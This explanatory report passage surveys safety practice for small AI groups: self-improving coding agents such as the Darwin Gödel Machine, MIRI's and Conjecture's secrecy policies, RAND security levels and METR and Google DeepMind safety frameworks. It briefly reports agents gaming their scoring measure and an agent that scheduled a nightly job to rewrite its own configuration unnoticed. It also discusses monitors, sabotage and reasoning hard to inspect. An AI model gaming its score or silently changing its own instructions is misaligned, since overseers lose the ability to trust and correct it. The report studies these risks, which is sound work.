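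The agents can rewrite the tools around the language model, but they can't change the model itself, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. This is recursive self-improvement in a narrow sense, and any law banning recursive self-improvement would have to specify whether rewriting the tools around a frozen model counts.

### Gains and costs

The harder benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, which many small groups could afford. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude made the code changes in that run too, but OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini attempted the tasks.

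The improvements were sensible but ordinary engineering. The agents learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, and to keep a record of failed attempts. The result roughly matched the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked but trailed the best closed ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a 50-task sample, so the full system's score is higher than the 30.7% above.

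| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for perhaps 11 of the 30 points the full system gained. The archive seems to have contributed more. These comparisons are fairly rough because the paper reports repeated runs of the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

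The best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks when run on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet without further evolution, against 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. The benefit doesn't always carry over, as the best Polyglot agent gained almost nothing from its evolved program on that model. Still, a group that judges its system safe with one model would need to repeat the assessment whenever it switches to another.

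### What later systems have achieved

Scores have risen a long way since then. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a result of 56.7% on a 60-task SWE-bench sample. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) attributes that result to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. A later system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% on the same sample and 93.3% on Polyglot. These systems use different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the progress came from better search.

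In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and those instructions suited only coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite the improvement procedure as well. Jenny Zhang, first author on both papers, did the *Hyperagents* work as an intern at Meta.

The team evolved agents on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. It then used the evolved improvement procedures on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations they produced graders with a median accuracy of 0.63. The original procedure's graders were still at zero, mostly because they failed to answer in the required format. Over 200 iterations, agents starting from scratch reached 0.61 and those with a head start reached 0.64, a difference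 that could be due to chance. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The evolved procedures captured something general about improving agents, but there was no sign of runaway growth.

*Hyperagents* prevents agents from changing the tests, partly for safety, but suggests allowing this in future work. A small group could reasonably ask for outside review at that point. Testing each child before using it is also harder with Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as changing its own tools while it works on a task.

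### Precautions and released code

The agents in the original experiment ran in isolated environments with strict time limits and little network access. They could alter only their own Python code, and the team did not use them on real projects. The archive records each agent's ancestry and every code change, so a reviewer can trace a behaviour to the edit that introduced it. Some agents gamed the measure used to score them, but the team found no malicious behaviour.

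Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* says the work took place under human supervision. People monitored the agents' performance and code changes, but the software could test and store each child agent without their approval. It produced 80 child agents in two weeks, or about six a day, so one person could have read every change. A faster system would need an approval step or some way to choose which changes a person reads.

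Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but they add that "scaled up versions" could be. They don't say what size, score or ability would make a version unsafe.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository on GitHub contains the loop, the first agent and the prompts, with a link to logs of everything the language models wrote. Anyone with accounts at both OpenAI and Anthropic can use it to repeat the work. The repository carries a warning that users will be running untrusted, model-written code that could behave destructively, and that they accept this risk by using it.

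Sakana AI set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the company says its earlier systems produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment. It promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build in "verifiable safeguards", which it doesn't describe. Reports of failures would help other small groups. But the company also wants self-improvement to work on modest computing budgets, so that countries without huge data centres can use it. If it succeeds and publishes the method, many others could repeat the work on similar budgets, which is what Byrnes fears.

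### Why open-ended search is hard to assess in advance

Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new things instead of stopping at one best answer. Developers choose the test but not the solutions it selects. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain the difficulty this creates by separating what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people, who have desires of their own and use birth control, and this would have been hard to predict from the reward alone.

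They compare the designer of such a search to "the regulator of an economy", who sets incentives and then sees what people do with them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a mild case, because its tasks never change and its agents only write code. Even so, its developers couldn't have predicted which tools the agents would build. Reviewing each change separately wouldn't have let them predict the outcome either, because some changes that lowered the score led to the best agent many generations later.

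Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, put the problem formally. Let R be the harm that an observer expects from an output, given everything seen so far, and let ε be the most harm the observer would accept. A safety certificate fails if

R(earlier output) ≤ ε but R(later output) > ε

An open-ended system keeps moving away from the outputs that the observer has seen, so a single test before release covers less and less of what it does. A developer can't assume that later outputs will be harmless, although the definition doesn't imply that they will be dangerous. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent built with OpenClaw that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

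### Proposals for safer search

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments. One is to stop a search partway, restart several copies from the same point with different random choices, and measure how far apart they end up. If the copies diverge widely, a safety review of one run is weak evidence about the next. Few small groups could do this on SWE-bench, where a run costs $22,000. On Polyglot, testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $5, so testing 80 agents would cost at most $400, plus the cost of using Claude to change the code.

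They also suggest a benchmark for what they call selective discovery. The researcher gives the search a list of things to find and a list of things it must never produce, then measures whether it can find those on the first list without producing any on the second. This would be useful for a group worried about dangerous capabilities, if it can name them in advance. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) recommends borrowing existing methods from reinforcement learning for exploring safely and penalising large side effects.

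Sheth and colleagues want checks throughout the search. A person could decide which variants may have descendants, with cheap automatic monitors referring doubtful ones to them. A "complexity budget" could limit how much each generation changes, so that reviewers can keep up. They also call for repeated safety tests, adversarial testing of the whole process, and compulsory audits of sufficiently capable systems. They don't give the definition a regulator would need most, that of "sufficiently capable".

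A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine could easily adopt the budget. The software already records every edit, so it could reject a child that changes too many lines. But the budget would slow progress, and a short edit can still be harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a part of the system that the agents can't modify and that can halt the rest.

Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on the project, also wants to use open-ended search to find weaknesses in other AI systems. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the dangers but thinks the benefits are likely to outweigh them. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he would rather help make it safe. Viviane Clay gave a similar reason for building Monty in the open, and both arguments face the objection that such work could hasten a dangerous technology.

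### Another company's model as a form of oversight

Although the search is evolutionary, every agent in the original experiment depended on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues say they used the models through the providers' services, followed the terms of service and didn't try to get round the usage policies. Each company could therefore set conditions, monitor requests and close the account. The agents could rewrite their prompts and tools but not the model itself, so they couldn't change what the provider had trained it to refuse. Claude's rate limits also influenced the research in a small way, as they were part of the reason the team chose o3-mini for Polyglot.

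A system that evolved programs from nothing, as Hyperon's MOSES can, would have no such outsider.

This oversight is weaker than it sounds. The paper mentions no review of the experiment by either company. OpenAI's o1 proposed the code changes and Claude made them, so each provider handled only part of the loop, and a request to improve a file-editing tool looks like ordinary programming. A provider would recognise self-improvement only if it connected many such requests or the group told it. A small group could voluntarily describe the experiment to its provider before starting.

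The group can also replace Claude with a downloaded model. Liu and colleagues got their scores of 78.3% and 93.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download and run. Alibaba can't watch or cut off a copy on someone else's computer. The code for the Darwin Gödel Machine is public, so making the switch is mostly routine programming.

Training a model in-house would remove the dependence on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this for later because training is so expensive. Clune's new company, Recursive Superintelligence, may be able to afford it. It had fewer than 30 staff when it raised $650 million, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). In July 2026 it signed a $410 million cloud-computing deal with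 Amazon. Such a company is small only in headcount, and a large training run could bring it above the legal compute thresholds. It would also still depend on Amazon for computing power.

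## Groups that kept research secret: MIRI and Conjecture

Most of the groups described so far publish their methods or, like Sakana AI, promise to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture, an AI company in London, chose to keep much of their work secret. Both were trying to make AI safer but feared that their ideas could also help others build dangerous AI sooner. They published their reasons and some of their rules, so other small groups can learn from them.

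### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights that underlies nearly all modern AI. It wanted a method that was as widely useful but that let people understand the resulting system and give it the intended goals. It wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed. The staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their ideas, and hoped to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

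The technical details have mostly stayed secret. In *2018 update* (2018), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI.

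Soares's main argument was that nobody can tell early on what an insight will lead to. One of his two mathematical examples was interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. This keeps track of errors but doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. His other example, probability theory, can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An insight of that kind might help everyone build more powerful AI, and the consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

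He also thought openness was making his colleagues timid. Some avoided whole areas of thought because they would first have had to work out whether an idea was safe to share. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process and the support of everyone present. Researchers reported thinking more freely there. The evidence is weak because it comes from people who already liked the idea, but people arguing about secrecy usually overlook this benefit.

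A third reason was that Soares would rather spend time on more research than on explaining half-finished ideas to people who had no use for them yet. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

Researchers also kept some work secret from each other, and this began before the 2018 announcement. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, an essay by a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017, describes an instruction not to ask other researchers about their projects, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work. Intelligence agencies separate staff similarly to limit the damage from a leak. In a small research group, this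 separation also cuts people off from the few colleagues who could tell them an idea is wrong.

### What it cost and how the programme ended

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get criticism from visitors and people elsewhere, and persuade donors that the work deserved support. Soares planned to offset some of the hiring problem and expected to bear the full effect of most of the others, but he still predicted that the policy would make research faster overall. In the same announcement, MIRI asked engineers to join a programme whose technical content it wouldn't describe.

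Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new projects. Soares didn't know whether the programme had failed because of how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. The update doesn't estimate how many recruits or how much useful criticism MIRI had lost because of its secrecy.

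Secrecy made MIRI's failure less useful to others, though it would be unfair to blame the failure itself on secrecy, because ambitious research often fails in public too. Anyone now looking for an alternative to gradient descent can't find out which approaches MIRI tried, and may spend years repeating them. A description of dead ends would probably be among the safer things to release, though a failed project can still contain a dangerous idea.

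The effect on funding was milder than Soares had feared. MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and spent slightly more than $7.4 million. Smaller donors were in a worse position, because they couldn't distinguish a group with important secrets from one that had nothing worth publishing. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked for at least an outline of the secret projects, including the type of work, the hours spent and whether each was still active. An employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason MIRI doesn't publish full lists of its work, and that it prefers donors who are willing to fund experiments without a detailed justification for each. The reader's request was still sensible, because a group could publish most of that information without revealing any technical ideas.

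In December 2020, most of MIRI's other research was also still secret by default, with some exceptions in mathematics. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it now campaigns for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its recent output includes a book for general readers and studies such as Barnett's on the compute behind algorithmic innovations, all meant to reach as many people as possible. The employee who answered the donor wrote that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago". It is unclear whether the rule still formally applies, but much of MIRI's current work has to be public to serve its purpose.

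### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture started with four employees in late 2021 and soon had more than 20. It expected some of them to discover ways of making AI more capable while studying how to make it safe. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) sets out what they should do when that happens. An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, but the policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, which excludes things like embarrassing facts about the company. Outsiders including Byrnes and Yudkowsky commented on drafts.

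The policy sorts code repositories, projects and, where possible, loose ideas into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How it becomes less secret |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | A looser group, such as the whole company or some outside safety researchers | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
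| Public | Anyone | Not applicable |

The coordinator was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Before someone was added to a secret project, the other members had to have a chance to object, and Leahy settled disagreements. Staff were to share secrets aloud where possible instead of writing them down. If asked, they were to say openly that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

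Some of the examples protect more than inventions. Conjecture wanted to hide even its interest in a published technique for training networks faster, because that interest might draw attention to the technique. This secrecy makes sense if other developers are watching, but it would also stop an employee from asking an outside expert whether the technique works.

Conjecture would immediately dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior managers. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate and explain the decision to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, a named colleague would judge the case, possibly with outside reviewers. To encourage people to report accidental leaks quickly, the company promised leniency, especially in the first few months. That is a good rule for a small team, where a frightened employee could easily hide a mistake. The whole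 company would review the policy every quarter.

The policy is weakest on how to decide what counts as dangerous. It gives five examples, all about training networks faster, and otherwise leaves the decision to project leaders and the coordinator. It makes secrecy the default for any project that could conceivably advance capabilities, which is cautious but covers a great deal of AI research. The person with the most power to settle disputes also ran a company that needed investors and products. Trusted outsiders had to approve publication, but keeping something secret required no outside approval.

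In February 2023 Conjecture made "cognitive emulation" its main safety plan. It aimed to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps, with limits that people can understand and predict, instead of training one large network without knowing how it will behave. A good way of combining such steps could also make AI more capable, so much of the engineering would probably count as secret under the 2022 policy. But if the system is safe because people can follow its reasoning, outsiders need to see a fair amount of the design to check that claim. Otherwise they have to trust Conjecture, much as they have to trust a company whose language model they can't interpret.

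The policy remains on Conjecture's website, but that doesn't show whether staff still follow it.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

Model weights are at least a definite thing to guard. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take

2×10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 1.6×10⁵ seconds, or about 44 hours.

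A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers, limit how fast data leaves them and watch for large transfers. These measures help a small group less, because a small model can fit on a memory stick.

An algorithmic insight can be much smaller still. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights also end up in code, slides, messages and people's memories, so securing a single server would not protect them. The 20 experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference and former staff who take what they know to a new job.

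A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but usually needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to profit from a stolen idea. A thief who has these can apply the idea to one model after another. Needing these resources makes theft harder, which gives frontier companies some protection. A group working on brain-like AI would have much less protection if Byrnes is right about how little computing power such AI needs.

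### What a team of ten could afford

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five cumulative security levels by the attacker that each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the levels and added measures for protecting ideas.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures added for ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days and $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
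| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted messages, need-to-know sharing, training, formal exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Secrecy labels, screening of new staff, no personal devices, checks on outside code |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded and soundproof rooms, two-person access, travel rules |
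| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a state behind them | Government-style clearances, no remote work, separate suppliers, living quarters on site |

RAND wrote this for frontier developers and didn't estimate what it would cost small groups. Still, a team of ten could probably reach the second level with ordinary commercial software and a few days of one person's time. Most of that level is good office practice, such as encrypting laptops and closing accounts when people leave. It deserves priority because the experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and poisoned software packages.

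A small group can meet only part of the third level. Access lists, nondisclosure agreements and a ban on personal devices cost little, and Conjecture's policy already had the first two. Monitoring staff for suspicious behaviour is harder in a group of ten, where the person doing it shares an office with everyone else. Compartments, which RAND treats as the main defence for ideas, also work badly at this size. Splitting staff into three groups of three would limit a leak, but a cognitive architecture depends on how its parts fit together, so someone has to know most of the design. At Conjecture, that person was Leahy. RAND's highest level forbids staff to work across the most sensitive compartments. By that standard, the coordinator was the company's biggest weakness, but without one nobody could have judged the combined risk of its projects.

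Few small groups could reach the fourth level. An attacker at that level can spend $10 million on one operation, more than MIRI spent in 2020. A team could ban phones from a meeting room, but shielded buildings and independent checks on the origin of its hardware would take most of its money and attention. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that developers might need government help with vetting, secure buildings and suppliers to reach the fifth level, and that preparations could take years. Sella Nevo, who led the work on weights, has proposed a national programme to reach this level (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A government would be unlikely to offer such help to a ten-person group it had never heard of, and a group that accepted help might lose much of its independence.

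Online coding assistants also make secrecy harder, because they receive parts of a programmer's code. RAND's fourth security level bans assistants that run on someone else's computers. To meet it, a secretive team would have to run a downloaded model itself or give up a tool that its competitors use every day. Before worrying about foreign spies, the team should find out what its coding assistant's provider stores and who can read it.

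### What an open project still has to protect

An attacker could change the code that people download from an open project, even though the project has no secret design to steal. RAND's experts thought attacks through open-source software were feasible even for amateurs. The attacker might submit a useful-looking change with a hidden flaw, take over a package that the project depends on, or steal the password of someone who can publish new versions. At a busy project like the Thousand Brains Project, somebody has to read every change before the team accepts it.

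A small team can take the usual precautions, such as requiring a second person to approve each change, using fixed versions of outside packages, and opening unfamiliar code on a separate machine. It can also protect the keys and accounts used for releases, the sort of thing SingularityNET's attacker exploited. A corrupted update to robots that people use at home or at work could do more immediate harm than a stolen paper.

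Some information should stay private even when all the code is public, including users' names and email addresses, recordings from their devices, and reports of security flaws the team hasn't fixed. A project that tests its system on medical scans, for example, needs the patients' permission and somewhere safe to keep the images. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal almost entirely with theft, so their levels are an incomplete guide for a group mainly worried about tampering.

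### What secrecy buys

Secrecy can slow imitators, but the delay depends on how soon someone else has the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Even the few months of testing that Byrnes hopes for might be valuable, but neither MIRI's announcement nor Conjecture's policy lists any tests for that time. Both mainly cover who may know a result, and a group could follow either one fully and still learn very little about whether its system was dangerous.

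The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check what the group says about itself. In MIRI's 2018 announcement, Soares said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how a system can trust the successors it builds and bears directly on whether recursive self-improvement could be safe. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Without a paper, readers had to take his word for it. A company that said its secret system was safe would be asking for the same trust with far more at stake.

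Publishing doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Soares complained that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood the purpose of the research, and few outsiders were working on the same questions. A group whose papers nobody reads loses less criticism by going silent, at least until its work starts to succeed. It then needs critics much more but may not be used to talking to them.

A few trusted readers could restore some of the outside scrutiny that secrecy prevents. A major donor could send a researcher to read the secret work under a nondisclosure agreement and report on its quality. Conjecture could have asked its trusted outsiders to review secret projects as well as proposed publications. The group would still choose its own reviewers, so it should name them publicly and let them say if they disagree with its safety claims. This takes a team of ten a few days a year and adds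 the risk of one more person knowing the secret.

### Guidance on what to publish

Much of the general advice on publishing AI research assumes a finished paper or model. In 2019, OpenAI released smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 first and the largest one nine months later, because it was worried about misuse. A group can't release an idea in smaller versions, though it can announce a result without the method, or describe a method without releasing code. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, recommended in 2021 that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers and that research leaders consider them earlier in a project. The advice to research leaders is more useful to a group like the Thousand Brains Project, which publishes ideas before code.

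Older writing on infohazards, much of it about biology, raises helpful questions. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* warns about giving practical details to careless people, drawing attention to a dangerous subject, and releasing information that becomes harmful only after later advances. The last risk is the most relevant to AI. A learning rule that does nothing impressive today might become dangerous once somebody finds the missing piece or runs it on a larger machine. The summary also lists the risks of secrecy, including slower progress and workers not knowing what their part of a project is for.

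A group can ask these questions quickly, though they don't settle exactly what to keep secret. RAND's report adds more practical ones: how easily someone could explain the idea, who already knows it, where it is written down, whether outsiders could infer it from the system's behaviour, and how long it will stay valuable. Suppose a ten-person team finds a learning rule that fits in one paragraph and works in many kinds of network. If all ten people know the rule and it is already in the team's chat history, it will be hard to keep secret. The team would have done better to agree in advance that whoever makes such a discovery first tells one named colleague, and that the two of them consult an outside reader before anyone presents it at the weekly meeting.

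## Frontier companies' safety frameworks and the newer companies without large language models

The largest AI companies have put much more effort than MIRI or Conjecture into testing whether their work is dangerous. A small group could borrow the method from the companies' frontier safety frameworks without waiting for a law to require it. The companies wrote these frameworks with language models in mind, and the parts vary widely in how well they suit other designs.

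METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has released a template safety framework that anyone may copy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written from the point of view of an imaginary company, with blanks to fill in, and draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on Californian law. METR doesn't consider the template state of the art or believe that it makes the risks acceptable. Google DeepMind's own framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is currently at version 3.1, which dates from April 2026.

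### Dangers and thresholds

Both frameworks use the same basic procedure. The developer identifies a danger, decides what level of capability would make it serious, and tests whether the system has reached that level. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and security, then reassesses the risk before release.

| Danger | Threshold in METR's example | Threshold at Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
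| Cyberattacks | Solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take an expert 8 hours; a higher tier starts at 40 hours | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Makes non-experts much more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill over 100 people | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale |
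| AI research | Completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert 40 hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Substantially speeds up AI progress; a higher level starts when it can replace any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost |
| Loss of control | Is 80% reliable at software tasks that take over 8 hours, or reasons in ways that are hard to monitor, among other signs | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |
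| Manipulation | Left blank | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high |

Most of these dangers would be just as serious in a system of a completely different design. For example, a pathogen made with help from an evolved program would be as deadly as one made with help from a language model. Google's thresholds for AI research would need rewording, though. A ten-person group could replace "any team of researchers at Google" with its own team, but the lower threshold depends on AI progress accelerating beyond its historical rate, and a new method has no historical rate to compare with.

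Neither list includes the most obvious danger of a robot, that it might injure someone nearby. METR expects developers to add dangers of their own. One consideration it takes from California's law is whether an act would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and a group that builds robot controllers could start with that question.

### Tests for a system that doesn't use language

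METR suggests more than a dozen published tests, including virology questions, laboratory protocols, hacking challenges and machine-learning projects, but says there is no clear way to translate the scores into real-world harm. Nearly all the tests require a system to read instructions and answer in text or code. Monty would score zero on every one. A zero on virology questions is decent evidence that a chatbot can't help with virology, but Monty's zero would show only that it can't read.

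That gap matters most for systems that act in the physical world. METR's threshold for biological weapons concerns expert guidance to people, but a machine that operated laboratory equipment could do some of the work itself. A better test for such a machine would be a harmless task that needs the same skills, perhaps in a simulator. Designing that test would require the expertise of someone like a virologist, whom a group of ten is unlikely to employ.

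METR's method of measuring tasks by how long they take people is easier to transfer. A group could time skilled people on assembly or planning tasks, then find the longest ones its system can complete. But the link between these times and danger is based on language models doing software work. If evidence shows that the measure no longer predicts what models can do on their own, METR takes that as a sign that a model may have become dangerous.

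Google DeepMind also tries to draw out a model's full ability, with extra tools and computing time, because other people may try harder than its own testers. For a cognitive architecture, this would mean adding knowledge. A Soar agent with 50 rules for stacking blocks can do almost nothing else, and a team that tested it would learn little about what the same architecture could do with 50,000 rules about computer networks. Since Soar's code is public, anyone could write those rules. A cautious team would therefore test the strongest agent it could build and describe in its report what it had left out.

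### Systems that keep learning

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before first releasing it outside the company. After each further round of training, it checks the model for new abilities and repeats the full assessment if they could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It counts later versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

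This schedule doesn't fit Monty, which can learn whenever it encounters a new object. There is no finished round of training after which to run a check, and two copies that start out identical will differ after a month in different buildings. The developer could switch off learning before release, but that would remove one of the main reasons for building Monty.

METR's example calls for testing on more occasions. It calls for quick tests at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and before the developer gives the system new tools, lets more teams use it or relies on it for important internal work. The compute trigger is barely relevant to Soar or Monty, but the other triggers would work for any design.

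METR also wants developers to fully reassess their most capable released models every six months, with some exceptions. That may be often enough for a system that is learning to recognise coffee cups, but six months would be much too long to wait with the fast-learning kind of system that Byrnes expects.

A group could instead choose triggers that measure learning directly. Soar's team, for example, could count the rules that an agent adds through chunking and retest after every thousand. The Darwin Gödel Machine already gives each new agent 10 programming tasks, and a short safety test could be added at the same stage. Counting rules is imperfect, because one rule may add many new abilities while the next 999 add almost none. It is still better than waiting for training to end, because these agents never stop learning.

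### Security when there is no weights file

Both frameworks use RAND's security levels for model weights. METR asks for level 3 before a company starts developing a model that would reach its thresholds for weapons or the lower cyber tier, and level 4 for the AI research threshold and the higher cyber tier. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 with some extra measures for misuse, level 3 for a model that speeds up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace a research team.

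A ten-person team that adopted METR's example word for word couldn't meet all the level 3 requirements alone, so it would have to stop or find outside help just when its research became most promising. That may be the right outcome, but the team should know about this before signing.

METR exempts models that are less capable than some model anyone can download. This makes sense for language models, since a thief gains little by stealing a weaker one. The comparison is harder for an alternative design. Monty is worse at chemistry than any downloadable language model, but a future version might still be better than all of them at controlling a robot's hand.

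The larger difficulty is deciding what to secure. A Soar agent's abilities come from its rules, its memories and the public code that runs them. Hyperon would spread its knowledge across many people's machines. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses models whose weights belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, and its search improved only ordinary code. A framework for such systems would have to start with a list of everything needed to reproduce the dangerous ability, and then identify which items are still secret. If none are, the security part of the framework protects only against tampering.

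Google DeepMind accepts part of this point. It expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", and gives this as a reason not to recommend more than level 3 for the weights. The same reasoning implies that the workflows need protection too, but Google DeepMind focuses on weights in its framework and doesn't spell this out.

### Safeguards and reports

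Many safeguards against misuse depend on the developer running the model on its own computers and selling access. METR's example includes checking customers' identities, blocking harmful requests, monitoring use and banning abusive accounts. The Thousand Brains Project can't do any of these, because its users run Monty themselves and could delete a safeguard from the code. METR also suggests filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. A system that explores with its own sensors partly determines its own training data, so its developer would have to limit where it can go.

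The controls on what a system can do transfer much better. METR asks developers to give AI agents as few permissions as possible, log their changes to code and data, and require a person's approval for high-stakes decisions. Sakana AI's isolated environments and its archive of every code change already cover some of this. These controls require few resources and don't depend on whether the system uses language or where it stores its knowledge.

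METR also wants developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable, so that a monitor can catch a model planning sabotage. It warns against scaling up designs that reason in "continuous latent space", meaning long lists of numbers instead of words. If a company does so anyway, METR wants it to be open about the risks and develop ways to inspect the system's reasoning. Soar's reasoning is easy to inspect because people can read the rules that fire, but a brain-like network might do very badly by this standard.

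Reporting mostly takes labour. Under METR's example, the developer writes a report on each model before release and publishes summaries. Disclosure is required for a model that could sabotage its developer, even if the company uses the model only internally. A model that reaches the AI research threshold needs a written argument for its safety, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation. Google DeepMind promises less to outsiders, saying that it "aims to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

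Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate assessments for each danger and accounts of testing by outsiders. No group of ten will write a report like that, but METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a more realistic template. METR wrote it for developers of foundation models, which are large models trained for many uses, whose systems are behind the leading ones. It starts with inexpensive preliminary tests and keeps the full set of measures for later. A group with another design would have to replace the tests, but any group could write two pages on what it tested, what it found and what would make it test again.

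### Google DeepMind's bet on the current paradigm

The frameworks fit language models so closely partly because their developers expect that kind of AI to continue. Google DeepMind's technical plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), defends this expectation. Its first assumption is that frontier AI will keep developing within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.

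They define the paradigm broadly. It uses learning and search to turn more computation and data into ability, and better algorithms to use those resources efficiently. It includes language models and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Their two examples of rival paradigms are computer emulations of particular people's minds and systems that make very little use of learning. Soar, with its many handwritten rules, is at least partly outside the definition. The brain-like AGI that Byrnes predicts is hard to place, because it would learn but wouldn't need scale.

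Shah and colleagues consider the possibility that the current paradigm might stall before it produces dangerous AI. They think this is unlikely before about 2030, which is as far ahead as they try to look, because computing power, data and algorithms can plausibly keep improving at roughly their past rates. If the paradigm does stall, their safety plan becomes less relevant, but there is also much less danger.

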